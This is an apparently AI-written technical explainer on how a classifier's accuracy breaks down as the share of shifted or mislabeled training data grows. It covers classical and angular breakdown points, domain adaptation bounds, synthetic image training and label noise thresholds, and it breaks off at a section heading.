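# Why a classifier's accuracy can collapse when nearly all of its training data come from a shifted distribution

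## Shifted training data and what a breakdown point is

A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as an image or a stretch of DNA, to one of a fixed set of classes. A learning algorithm builds this function from training examples, which are inputs labeled with their classes. Textbook theory assumes that the training examples come from the same source as the inputs the classifier will later be used on. In practice, such examples are often scarce or expensive, so people fill out the training set with similar data, such as older recordings, images from the web, or simulator output. Statisticians have studied since the 1960s how much data from other sources a method can tolerate before its result becomes useless. Their usual measure is the breakdown point, which takes some care to apply to classifiers.

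### The set-up

The *target distribution* is the distribution of inputs and labels on which the classifier must be accurate. Accuracy is the share of new examples from this distribution that the classifier labels correctly. The training set contains n *clean examples* from the target distribution and m *shifted examples* from a different one, the *shifted distribution*. The *shifted fraction* is ρ = m/(n+m), so with 100 clean and 9,900 shifted examples, ρ is 0.99. The learning algorithm has no record of which examples are clean unless someone has set aside a trusted set of them.

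A *hypothesis* is one candidate classifier among those the algorithm can produce, for instance one line that divides a plane in two, or one setting of a neural network's weights. A *loss* scores a hypothesis on a single example. The simplest is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. *Empirical risk minimization* chooses the hypothesis with the lowest average loss over all training examples, each counted equally. *Chance accuracy* is what a rule that ignores the input can score: 1/K when K classes are equally common. (If one class makes up 90 percent of the cases, naming it every time scores 90 percent, so an accuracy figure means little without the class proportions beside it.)

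The average that empirical risk minimization looks at splits into two parts:

average loss = (1 − ρ) × (average loss on clean examples) + ρ × (average loss on shifted examples).

Suppose that, in the training set with 100 clean and 9,900 shifted examples, hypothesis A gets 99 more of the shifted examples right than hypothesis B does. A then has the lower total 0–1 loss, even if it gets 98 more of the clean examples wrong. The formula also shows that a large ρ does damage only when no single hypothesis has the lowest loss on both parts. If one does, the algorithm picks it at every ρ.

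When ρ is small, the shifted examples can't change a hypothesis's 0–1 error much, whatever they look like. Lecué and Lerasle (2017), in *Robust machine learning by median-of-means*, show that for every hypothesis at once, the error over all examples differs from the error over the clean ones by at most 2ρ. This bound is useful at ρ = 0.01, but it guarantees nothing from ρ = 0.5 on, because two error rates can never differ by more than 1. Minimizing the 0–1 loss is also NP-hard, and so computationally infeasible in general. Practical algorithms instead minimize a more tractable substitute, such as the logistic loss or the hinge loss of the support vector machine. The bound fails for these losses because they grow without limit as an example moves farther onto the wrong side of the decision boundary.

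### What can shift

Suppose a hospital wants to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but has few scans of its own. It might add scans from an older machine, whose images are grainy but correctly diagnosed, which is a shift in the inputs. It might instead add scans as clear as its own, but with diagnoses that a program extracted from written reports and sometimes got backwards, which is a shift in the labels. If the extra scans came from a screening programme where one patient in a thousand is ill, compared with one in two at the hospital, the class proportions would shift. Or the scans might come from a clinic that examines its sickest patients in bed, using a portable machine that prints a mark in the corner of each image. The mark predicts pneumonia in the clinic's scans but not in the hospital's, so the link between the mark and the label has shifted. Such a mark is called a *shortcut feature*.

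Input shifts vary in strength as well as frequency. The *corruption level* p, which is easy to confuse with ρ, is the probability that any one feature of an input, such as a pixel or a DNA base, is replaced by another value. A classifier can be usable even if its training set has no clean examples. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026), every training image was corrupted, so ρ was 1 while p varied. At p = 0.75 a human can hardly recognize the training images, but the networks still reached roughly 80 to 90 percent accuracy on clean images of handwritten digits, where chance is 10 percent.

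### The classical breakdown point

Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in his doctoral thesis of 1968 and a paper of 1971. David Donoho and Peter Huber gave the simpler version for finite samples in 1983, a history that Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, summarize. Take a sample x of N observations and an estimator T, which is any rule that computes a value from the sample. An adversary may replace k of the observations with anything at all. The breakdown point is the smallest fraction that lets the adversary push the estimate arbitrarily far:

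breakdown point = min { k/N : sup |T(x′) − T(x)| = ∞ },

where x′ runs over all samples that differ from x in at most k observations.

The numbers 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 have a mean of 6 and a median of 6. Replacing the 8 with 8,000 raises the mean to 1,604.4 but leaves the median at 6. The median stays at 6 even if the 7 is also replaced with 7,000, and it changes only at the third such replacement. So the mean has a breakdown point of 1/N, which tends to zero in large samples. The median has a breakdown point of about 1/2, the highest possible for a location estimator that shifts with the data when every value shifts by the same amount. *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (2026) proves that the same gap appears in neural networks that predict a number. Least-squares training has a breakdown point of zero, while training with a robust loss tolerates up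 to 50 percent contamination.

Lecué and Lerasle use a variant in which the adversary adds m observations to n good ones without replacing any. The contaminated fraction is then m/(n+m), and the breakdown point is 1/(n+1) for the mean and again 1/2 for the median. The choice between adding and replacing matters a great deal for a classifier at high ρ, though it hardly matters for the median.

### Why classifiers need another definition

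Davies and Gather noted in *Breakdown and Groups* (2005) that the breakdown point has been most successful in problems of location, scale and regression. It is harder to apply to classifiers because it requires an estimate to go to infinity. A linear classifier computes b + β·x for an input x, where β is a vector of coefficients and b a constant, and predicts a class from the sign. Multiplying both b and β by a thousand leaves every prediction the same, so accuracy depends much more on the direction of β than on its length.

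Zhao, Yu and Liu (2018) prove in *Assessing Robustness of Classification Using an Angular Breakdown Point* that the length of β usually cannot diverge. If the training objective penalizes large coefficients, β stays finite whatever the adversary does. Without a penalty, β stays finite as long as no line separates the classes perfectly. In either case, the classifier never breaks down by the classical definition.

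Their small example contradicts this. Two classes of 100 points each scatter around (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in the plane. The best boundary is the vertical axis, with an error rate of about 0.16. They replaced one of the 200 points, from the right-hand class, with an outlier that kept its label but lay far to the left, near (−240, 0). The error rates of logistic regression and AdaBoost rose to 0.45 and that of a support vector machine to 0.445, close to the 0.5 of guessing, although all the coefficients stayed bounded. Because the losses are unbounded, a single point far enough out on the wrong side adds more to the total loss than all the others together, and training turns the boundary until it no longer does.

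Zhao and colleagues therefore define the *angular breakdown point* as the smallest fraction of replaced examples at which the fitted coefficient vector β̂ is at least 90 degrees from the best one, β₀ (β̂·β₀ ≤ 0). In the example above, a classifier at a right angle to β₀ has an accuracy of exactly one half, wherever its boundary lies. With other distributions, it may still partly distinguish the classes. For a linear classifier with an unbounded, decreasing loss, the angular breakdown point is 1/N, as low as the mean's. With a loss that levels off, such as the sigmoid loss, the number of outliers needed for breakdown grows in proportion to N under mild conditions. However, the proof concerns the true minimum of a non-convex problem, which an algorithm may fail to find. Werner (2021), in *Quantitative robustness of instance ranking problems*, notes an extension to more than two classes.

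A deep network has no single direction to measure. Okuno and Yagishita (2023), in *Outlier-robust neural network training*, note that the parameters and outputs of a linear model break down together, but that bounded parameters in a neural network guarantee little about its outputs. In their regression experiments, networks trained with robust losses still fit the outliers. They define breakdown by the fitted function instead of the parameters, and say it occurs when a measure of how sharply that function varies becomes infinite. Accuracy can't break down in this sense because it always lies between 0 and 1.

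Lecué and Lerasle define failure by performance, which is more useful here. Their *breakdown number* is the smallest number of arbitrary points that, added to N good ones, makes the estimator miss a stated error level at a stated confidence. They define it for regression with squared loss and apply it to median-of-means estimators, which split the data into blocks, average within each block and take the median of the averages. Outliers can spoil only the blocks they fall into, so the median stays reliable while most blocks contain none. For estimating a vector of d coordinates under noise of variance σ² at the best attainable rate, the breakdown number is of order σ²d, regardless of N. The best attainable error shrinks as data accumulate, and so does the tolerable fraction of outliers. For a fixed error level, the tolerable number of outliers grows with N, because once outliers exceed the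 order of σ²d, the error rate is of the order of their share of the data.

### The working definition

In Hampel's view, "different needs require different definitions", and two other works define breakdown using a stated tolerance instead of infinity. In *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, Ke and Avella Medina (2026) define it as the smallest fraction of observations whose change can move a statistic by at least a chosen amount η. An adversary still chooses the changes, and the classical definition is recovered as η grows without limit. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) also fixes the contamination. Its breakdown point is the fraction of the sample that must be replaced by one particular value for the average estimate to leave a tolerance band. Because this measures only one kind of contamination, it can be much higher than the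 worst-case breakdown point.

Here, the *breakdown point* is the smallest shifted fraction ρ at which target accuracy, averaged over random draws of the training set, falls to a stated level. It depends on that level, the shifted distribution, the learning method and how ρ is raised. It can be far above one half because the shifted examples are drawn from a distribution rather than chosen by an adversary. It may also not exist. For example, with p = 0.75, the accuracy of the digit classifiers above would not fall to chance at any ρ, including 1. Comparing breakdown points at two levels helps distinguish a collapse from a gradual decline. Accuracy collapses if it falls to 80 percent at ρ = 0.95 and to chance at ρ = 0.96, but declines gradually if it reaches those levels at ρ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.99.

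### The fraction and the number of clean examples

There are two ways to push ρ towards one. One is to keep 100 clean examples and keep adding shifted ones, as in the addition version of the classical definition. The other is to fix the size of the training set, here at 10,000, and replace clean examples with shifted ones.

| Shifted fraction ρ | Shifted examples added to 100 clean ones | Clean examples left out of 10,000 |
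|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 0.9 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 9,900 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 99,900 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 999,900 | 1 |

At ρ = 0.99 the two training sets have the same make-up. At ρ = 0.9999 the set in the middle column still contains 100 clean examples, while the set in the right-hand column contains one. A learner that could identify the clean examples could discard the rest and do as well as 100 clean examples allow at every ρ in the middle column. If accuracy collapses there, the cause is how the learner uses the data or its inability to tell which examples are clean. In the right-hand column, the number of clean examples itself falls. At ρ = 0.999 there are ten, or about one for each of the ten classes, and no reweighting can make up for that unless the shifted examples also carry information about the target. A statement such as "accuracy fails at 99.9 percent" is therefore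 ambiguous unless it specifies the column.

Along the first route, adding some shifted data can reduce error on the target. *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) adds shifted examples to a fixed number of target examples. When target examples are few, target error first falls and then rises. When they are plentiful, the initial fall is smaller or absent because the model is already near the lowest attainable error. Data augmentation lowered the error overall, as did pre-training followed by fine-tuning, but neither removed the rise. The same ρ can therefore reduce or increase target error, depending on n.

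### Average and worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy can also hide a breakdown. Karr and Ruane (2026), in *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance*, trained a small neural network to tell which of three viruses a short DNA read came from. Before they degraded any data, it classified 76.2 percent of its training reads correctly. Its accuracy was 86 percent for SARS-CoV-2, 83 percent for an adenovirus and 59 percent for SARS-CoV (1,122 of 1,907 reads). *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, here 59 percent. With the breakdown level set at 60 percent, the network's worst-group accuracy is already below that level before any data are shifted, even though its average accuracy is well above it.

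Groups can also be defined by a shortcut instead of by class. The *majority group* is then the training examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label, and the *minority group* is those in which it does not. Suppose the mark on the X-rays agrees with the diagnosis in 95 percent of the training scans, and a classifier gets 99 percent of the majority group right and 10 percent of the minority group. Its average accuracy is 94.6 percent on test scans with the same mix, but 54.5 percent on the hospital's own scans, where the mark agrees with the diagnosis half the time. Worst-group accuracy is 10 percent on both. Anyone who tests on held-out training data sees only the 94.6 percent figure. Even on the target distribution, average accuracy stays high if the failing group is rare there too.

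Worst-group accuracy is harder to measure, though. Each test example needs a group label, and the worst group is often the smallest. With 20 test scans in a group and a true accuracy of 50 percent, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, which is large enough to make it uncertain at what value of ρ the group breaks down.

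## How shifted examples move the decision boundary

A training set that is 99.99 percent shifted can still produce an accurate classifier if every label is correct and the hypothesis class, the set of hypotheses the algorithm can choose from, is small and contains the true rule. When one of these conditions fails, accuracy on the target distribution can decline slowly, drop at a single value of ρ, or improve before it falls.

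### Correct labels and a simple rule

Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, the true label is 1 for every input above 0.5, and the learner may choose any single threshold. If 100 clean examples lie at random over the interval, a threshold that makes no mistakes on them must fall between the nearest clean example below 0.5 and the nearest one above it. That gap is about 0.02 wide on average, so the target error averages at most 2 percent. Adding a million correctly labeled shifted examples, all between 0.9 and 1, changes almost nothing, because nearly every threshold the learner might have chosen already labels them correctly. Correctly labeled examples, shifted or not, can narrow the gap if they fall inside it but cannot widen it.

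The same reasoning works for any finite hypothesis class H. A hypothesis with target error above ε labels one clean example correctly with probability below 1 − ε, and all n of them with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). The probability that any such hypothesis in the class survives all n clean examples is therefore at most |H|e^(−εn), where |H| is the number of hypotheses. Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every hypothesis that fits the clean examples perfectly:

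target error ≤ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / n.

A hypothesis that fits all n + m training examples also fits the n clean ones, so the bound applies to it too and does not depend on m. With 1,000 hypotheses, 100 clean examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 9.9 percent, whether the training set contains no shifted examples or a billion. Empirical risk minimization with the 0–1 loss always returns such a hypothesis, because the true rule is in the class and classifies every example correctly.

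Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026), in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, prove a version for infinite classes. Their bound depends on the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way (3 for straight lines in the plane):

target error ≤ 100 × (d log(n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n.

The bound holds even if an adversary sees the clean examples before choosing the m others, as long as the labels are correct. Its constant is large, so for straight-line classifiers in the plane and δ = 0.05, the bound drops below 1 only at about 2,300 clean examples. It gives no guarantee for a neural network whose VC dimension far exceeds n.

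Under these conditions, adding shifted examples to a fixed and sufficient number of clean ones never leads to a breakdown. Replacing clean examples with shifted ones weakens this guarantee, because n shrinks. With 1,000 hypotheses, the bound rises from 9.9 percent at n = 100 to 99 percent at n = 10.

Some learners with better guarantees on clean data are more fragile here. On clean data, the best achievable guarantee on expected error is of order d/n, and empirical risk minimization can be worse by a factor of log(n/d). The one-inclusion graph algorithm achieves the best guarantee, by a leave-one-out argument that treats the test input as one more draw from the same source as the training inputs. The algorithm lists all the ways in which hypotheses in the class label the training and test inputs together, and joins two labelings with an edge if they differ on exactly one input. It then directs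 the edges so that the largest number leaving any one labeling is as small as possible. If two labelings both fit the training data and differ only on the test input, the algorithm predicts the test label given by the labeling that the edge points to.

Larsen and colleagues construct a class of VC dimension 1 on which this algorithm fails. The inputs come in 2n pairs, and the target distribution draws only the first member of a pair. The true rule labels everything 0, while each other hypothesis labels one pair 1 and the rest 0. On clean data, the all-0 labeling typically has many edges, and at most one may lead away from it, so the prediction is rarely wrong. The adversary then adds the partner of every input in the clean sample. A hypothesis that labels one of these pairs 1 now differs from the truth on two training inputs, so its edge disappears. If the test input is not in the training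 data, only its edge remains, and the algorithm directs that edge at random. This happens for at least half of test inputs, so the expected error is at least 1/4, even though every training label is correct.

Ensembles that take a majority vote over classifiers trained on subsets of the data lose much less. A constant number of added examples is enough to remove the advantage of the best known ensembles, but their error only has to rise by a factor of log(n/d) for that to happen. Both failures require an adversary who sees the clean examples before adding others. If the added examples are independent of the clean ones, the expected error of the one-inclusion graph stays at or below d/(n+1). Shifted examples drawn from a fixed distribution meet this condition, but images found by searching for ones similar to those already in the data set may not.

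### A threshold pulled sideways

The guarantee fails when the target and shifted distributions have different best hypotheses. *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* gives an example that can be solved exactly. Each input is a single number. On the target distribution, two equally common classes follow normal distributions with means −μ and μ and a standard deviation of 1. On the shifted distribution, both means are larger by Δ. The learner is Fisher's linear discriminant, which here averages the inputs of each class and puts its threshold halfway between the two averages. The best threshold is 0 for the target distribution and Δ for the shifted one.

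With n clean and m shifted examples, the learned threshold has mean ρΔ and variance 1/(n+m). Averaging the target error over this variation gives

target error = ½ [Φ((ρΔ − μ)/s) + Φ((−ρΔ − μ)/s)], with s = √(1 + 1/(n+m)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The mean squared distance of the threshold from its best position is ρ²Δ² + 1/(n+m). The term ρ²Δ² is the squared bias, which grows as shifted examples pull the threshold to the right. The term 1/(n+m) is the variance, which shrinks with every example of either kind. For small displacements, the excess error is proportional to their sum, so a few mildly shifted examples can help before further ones do harm.

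That sum is smallest when the number of shifted examples, m, is n/(2nΔ² − 1), provided 2nΔ² is above 1. Otherwise, adding more shifted examples always helps. For large n, the best m is roughly 1/(2Δ²), which does not depend on n, so the useful amount of shifted data is closer to a fixed number than to a fixed fraction.

The paper illustrates this with n = 100, μ = 5, Δ = 1.6 and a standard deviation of 10, so the shift is only 0.16 standard deviations. It reports the lowest error at m = 28. The formula gives a minimum nearer 24, but the curve is so flat that the error is almost the same at both values. Target error starts at 30.94 percent, falls only to 30.93 percent, returns to its starting level at about m = 64 and approaches 31.08 percent as m grows without limit.

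Larger shifts do serious damage. When both n and m are large, s is close to 1 and the error depends on ρ, Δ and μ alone:

target error ≈ ½ [Φ(ρΔ − μ) + Φ(−ρΔ − μ)].

For μ = 1 and Δ = 2, this gives:

| Shifted fraction ρ | Threshold | Error on the upper class | Error on the lower class | Average target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 2% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 79% | 0.3% | 40% |
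| 0.99 | 1.98 | 84% | 0.1% | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 84% | 0.1% | 42% |

Average error rises gradually because the threshold moves in proportion to ρ. Each additional percentage point of ρ adds at most about 0.36 percentage points of error, and even with no clean examples, average error stays below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Error on the upper class is higher, passing 50 percent at ρ = μ/Δ (0.5 here), where average accuracy is still 74 percent.

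The breakdown point depends on the size of the shift. With μ = 1, average accuracy falls to 60 percent when ρΔ reaches about 1.83, which happens at ρ = 0.92 for Δ = 2 and at ρ = 0.18 for Δ = 10. For any Δ below about 1.83, there is no breakdown point at the 60 percent level.

### The same shift can cause a slope or a cliff

The decline is gradual partly because of the learner. If μ is still 1 but Δ is 6, the target classes are centered on −1 and 1, and the shifted classes on 5 and 7. The table compares the target errors of the discriminant and two other learners, all trained on unlimited data. One uses the single threshold that makes the fewest mistakes on the whole training distribution. The other can use three thresholds, so that the predicted class alternates along the line.

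| Shifted fraction ρ | Discriminant | Single threshold with fewest mistakes | Three thresholds with fewest mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 16% | 16% |
| 0.4 | 46% | 16% | 17% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 50% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 50% | 26% |

The discriminant averages positions, so even a few distant examples pull its threshold a long way. The 0–1 loss counts a mistake the same at any distance, so a single threshold chosen with this loss stays near 0 while clean examples are in the majority and jumps to about 6 as soon as they are not. Its target error rises abruptly from 16 to 50 percent at ρ = 0.5.

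With three thresholds, near 0, 3 and 6, the learner can fit both distributions fairly well. As shifted examples come to dominate, the middle threshold moves slowly towards the target's upper class, so target error rises slowly. At Δ = 6, most of the loss in accuracy therefore comes from a hypothesis class that is too small.

At Δ = 2, a richer class of classifiers does not solve the problem. The shifted distribution's lower class is centered on 1, exactly where the target's upper class is. Inputs near 1 therefore mostly have one label in the clean data and the opposite label in the shifted data, and any rule that depends only on the input has to assign the same label to both. A learner that cannot tell which examples are clean will assign the shifted data's label, because most of the examples are shifted.

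### Photographs

Neural networks show similar declines, even though they can represent far more complicated rules than three thresholds. *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* reports several experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, each using 100 target images. In one, a network learned to tell birds from cats, with upright photographs as the target and rotated ones as the shifted data. When the rotation was small, error on upright photographs kept falling as rotated ones were added to the training set. At 60 and 135 degrees, error fell at first and then rose, and it was higher with 20 rotated images per upright one (ρ = 0.95) than with fewer. At 135 degrees, a smaller network had higher error with 50 rotated images per upright one (ρ = 0.98) than with none. Results were similar when the shifted data were blurred photographs of frogs and horses. Adding slightly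 blurred images kept reducing error, while adding heavily blurred ones reduced it at first and then increased it.

Other sources of images gave mixed results. When the target data were 30 photographs of dogs, elephants and horses from the PACS collection, adding sketches of the same animals first lowered the error and then raised it. The error rose similarly for birds and planes in DomainNet, a larger collection of photographs, paintings and drawings. In a 40-class version of the DomainNet task, the error rose with two of the three kinds of shifted image.

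Shifted images did no harm in one combination, CINIC-10, which joins CIFAR-10 with shrunken images of the same ten classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. With CIFAR-10 as the target, every addition of ImageNet images reduced the error, though by less than additional CIFAR-10 images did.

The labels in the rotation experiment were correct, since a rotated bird is still a bird, and some network could plausibly classify both upright and rotated images well. The clean-count bound is no help because 100 images are very few for such a flexible hypothesis class. The tradeoff between variance and bias is a reasonable explanation for the rise in error, but the paper derives it only for the discriminant. Poor training settings are a less likely cause, because error still rose when the experimenters tuned the settings separately for each m, using a validation set of only target images.

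### The domain adaptation bound

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the best-known general bound on target error, which depends on two quantities, λ and D. λ is the lowest sum of target and shifted error that any single hypothesis achieves, so it is small only if one hypothesis does well on both distributions. The divergence D measures how differently the inputs are distributed, as far as the hypothesis class can detect. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of hypotheses, between how often the two disagree on target inputs and how often they disagree on shifted inputs.

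The proof takes three steps. The target error of any hypothesis h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on target inputs. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on shifted inputs by at most D/2. On shifted inputs, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement is at most the sum of their shifted errors. Together these give

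target error of h ≤ shifted error of h + D/2 + λ.

Unlabeled inputs are enough to estimate D. Ben-David and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell the two sources apart. The less accurate this classifier is, the smaller the divergence. Estimating λ requires labeled target examples.

For a mixture of clean and shifted examples that all count equally, the bound becomes

target error ≤ lowest possible target error + sampling term + 2ρ(D/2 + λ).

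The sampling term shrinks roughly as 1/√(n+m), while the last term grows in proportion to ρ. Giving the clean examples more weight reduces the last term but increases the sampling term. *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* finds that the bound does not predict the dip and rise of the discriminant's error, even though one term falls as the other rises. For n = 100, μ = 5, Δ = 1.6 and a standard deviation of 10, the bound at 95 percent confidence starts at about 2.55, although no error rate can exceed 1. With unlimited shifted data it falls to about 1.55, whereas the true error ends slightly higher than it began. For larger shifts, the bound's shape agrees better with the true curve, but its value is still above 1.

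Much of the bound's looseness comes from λ. Suppose Δ = 0, so the "shifted" examples come from the target distribution. The best threshold still has an error of 30.9 percent on each distribution because the classes overlap, so λ is 0.617 and the last term reaches 1.23 at ρ = 1. The bound therefore includes a large penalty even when no data are shifted. Also, the error that a small displacement actually adds is proportional to the square of the displacement, while the penalty grows linearly in ρ from the first shifted example. The bound can be far too pessimistic even when λ = 0. If all labels follow a rule in the class, the D/2 part of the penalty may be large, although the clean-count bound shows that the shifted examples need not increase the error.

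Without λ, however, the bound would not be valid. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) studies learners that have labeled shifted examples but only unlabeled target inputs, so ρ = 1 for the labeled data. In one example, target and shifted inputs alternate along a line at tiny intervals. All the target inputs have label 1 and all the shifted inputs have label 0. Each input has one correct label, and D can be arbitrarily small because no interval contains many more points of one kind than of the other. The learner can choose only a single threshold, predicting 1 below it and 0 above it. A threshold that classifies every shifted input correctly is therefore wrong on nearly all target inputs.

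Target error in the example also changes abruptly if clean labeled examples are added to the training set. No single threshold can reproduce the alternating labels, so the classifier makes the fewest mistakes by giving nearly every point the majority label. With enough data, target error jumps from almost 0 to almost 100 percent as ρ passes one half, even though every label is correct. This can happen because the true rule is outside the hypothesis class.

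### Generated images as shifted data

Image generators have made it easy to build a training set in which nearly all the examples are shifted. For example, a user asks for pictures of a fox, labels each result "fox" and trains a classifier on them. The generated images form the shifted distribution, and real photographs form the target distribution.

*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) shows that whether training on generated images works depends on how well they cover the real ones. Suppose that the labels follow the same rule in both distributions, and that no kind of image is more than C times as common among real images as among generated ones. Then a classifier's excess error on real images (its error beyond the lowest possible) is at most C times its excess error on generated images. If the generator never produces some kinds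 of real image, no finite C exists. A sufficiently rich hypothesis class then contains a classifier that is nearly perfect on generated images and nearly always wrong on the missing kinds. More generated data cannot rule out this classifier, even when every real image has a very similar generated counterpart.

Odunlami and colleagues constructed a classifier with at most 0.5 percent error on 32,200 images that four generators had made as counterparts to ImageNet photographs, but 99.25 percent error on the real images. Normal training does not seem to produce such a classifier, since across a range of ordinarily trained networks, those with lower error on generated images tended to have lower error on real ones. The construction requires the classifier to change its answer abruptly between nearly identical images, and limiting how sharply it can vary restores a bound on the error.

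Theoretical results on mixtures of real and generated data mostly agree with the discriminant's behavior. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) predicts that test error is U-shaped in the ratio of generated to real data, with a best ratio that depends on the distance between the two distributions. For linear regression, *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) shows that when a fixed share of the data is generated, some excess error remains no matter how much data is added. The discriminant also has excess error that more data can't remove, because its threshold converges to ρΔ instead of 0. But this excess can be far too small to count as a collapse. With μ = 1, Δ = 2 and ρ = 0.1, the error converges to 16.3 percent, compared with 15.9 percent without shifted data.

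*High-dimensional Analysis of Synthetic Data Selection* (2025) finds that in linear regression, a shift in the mean of the inputs does not affect the error, while a shift in their covariance (how they spread and vary together) does. In that analysis, the same linear relation connects inputs and outputs in the real and generated data, so moving the inputs leaves the correct output for each input unchanged. A mean shift does matter in the discriminant example, because moving both classes to the right changes which label is more likely at a given input. The covariance result carried over to image classifiers to some extent, where choosing generated images whose covariance matched that of real ones improved accuracy.

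Generated labels can also come from an earlier classifier and repeat its mistakes. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) shows that when linear classifiers are repeatedly retrained on such data using empirical risk minimization, their error can stop falling once more than half the data are contaminated. It also shows that other algorithms can still bring the error towards zero.

In *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, Kua and Song (2026) trained four kinds of network on six image data sets, adding up to eight generated images per real one (ρ = 0.89). Each generator had learned only from the classifier's own training images, so it could not add information from other data. Test accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others. On five of the six data sets, generators whose images were easier to distinguish from real ones tended to help less, as one would expect if a larger shift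 means more bias. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the network that was most accurate on real data alone gained least, which fits the idea that shifted data help mainly by reducing variance. Part of any gain may come from longer training, because a larger training set also meant more optimization steps. Ordinary augmentation, such as cropping and rotating real images, could also produce most of the largest gains with the same number of steps.

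When all the training images are generated, ρ is 1 and only the kind of shift varies. In *Fast and Useful*, Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues (2026) trained a standard network, ResNet-50, on 500 generated images for each of 100 ImageNet classes and tested it on real photographs. They used distilled generators, which produce an image in a few steps instead of many. Accuracy was 17.1 percent with images from FLUX.2-klein and 18.3 percent with SD-Turbo, compared with 1 percent by chance.

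Bartkowiak and colleagues then adapted the first step of each generator to imitate the slower model from which it had been distilled, which made the images more varied. Accuracy rose to 43.8 and 43.7 percent, with the shifted fraction and number of images unchanged. Accuracy also depended on how closely the generator followed its prompt. It was only 20.1 percent when they adapted FLUX.2-klein to imitate a version of the slower model that followed the prompt more strictly.

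The pattern was similar on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Accuracy was 8.4 percent with the original FLUX.2-klein images, 34.2 percent with the adapted ones and 37.2 percent with images from the slower model. Increasing the number of original images from 100 to 1,281 per class changed accuracy little, much as adding shifted examples doesn't improve a threshold that has already settled at Δ. Adding more adapted images did improve accuracy.

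## When wrong labels outnumber right ones

When only the labels are shifted, training data can be useful even if most labels are wrong, because the right label only has to be more common than each wrong one.

### The plurality rule

Suppose a learner has unlimited data and can choose its answer separately for every input. Near a given input, the 0–1 loss of predicting a label is the share of training examples there that have a different label. The most common label, or *plurality label*, therefore has the lowest loss. The learner keeps predicting the right label until a wrong one becomes more common.

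A nearest-neighbor classifier applies this rule directly by predicting the most common label among a fixed number of the closest training examples. Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) found in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN* that convolutional networks, a standard type of image classifier, behave similarly. These networks give each class a score, with all scores summing to one, and in their experiments the scores roughly matched the label frequencies among nearby training examples. When they redrew 30 percent of the labels in CIFAR-10 at random from all ten classes, the right class scored about 0.73 and each other class about 0.03.

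### Three breakdown points

Suppose there are K classes, every clean example has the right label, and wrong labels are equally likely on all inputs. The breakdown point then depends on how the noisy labels are distributed among the classes.

| Labels of the shifted examples | Share of the right label | Share of the commonest wrong label | Breakdown point | With ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
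| Always one particular wrong class | 1 − ρ | ρ | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Spread evenly over the wrong classes | 1 − ρ | ρ/(K − 1) | (K − 1)/K | 0.9 |
| Drawn uniformly from all classes | 1 − ρ + ρ/K | ρ/K | 1 | 1 |

If every mislabeled cat is labeled "dog", "cat" remains the most common label for cats as long as 1 − ρ > ρ. If the errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes, the condition is 1 − ρ > ρ/(K − 1), which simplifies to ρ < (K − 1)/K. If the shifted examples' labels are instead drawn uniformly from all K classes, including the right one, those examples give each label a share of ρ/K. The clean examples add 1 − ρ to the right label's share, so it remains the most common as long as any clean examples are left.

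With unlimited data, accuracy falls abruptly at each threshold. Above the thresholds of 1/2 and (K − 1)/K, accuracy is zero, which is worse than guessing, because the learner consistently predicts a wrong label. With uniform draws, accuracy drops to chance at ρ = 1.

Published noise rates are easy to misread because "symmetric noise" can refer to either of the last two rows, as *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?* (2020) points out. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) draws replacement labels from all classes, so its "90 percent noise" on ten classes leaves 19 percent of labels correct. If the replacements excluded the true class, only 10 percent would be correct, and the right label would be no more common than each wrong one.

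*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) proves that the change at (K − 1)/K is abrupt when errors spread evenly over the wrong classes. In the paper's simulations, a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits stayed close to its best accuracy until about 90 percent of the labels were wrong, and logistic regression on two classes did so until about 50 percent were.

The rule needs stronger conditions if the inputs are ambiguous. Suppose 60 percent of images with a certain blurry appearance show cats and 40 percent show dogs. Annotators label 30 percent of the cats as dogs but make no mistakes on dogs, so the labels are 42 percent "cat" and 58 percent "dog". The learner predicts "dog", although "cat" is the better answer and most cats have the right label. Zhu and colleagues show that only errors spread evenly over the wrong classes are certain to preserve the best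 prediction for every target distribution.

### Errors concentrated on some inputs

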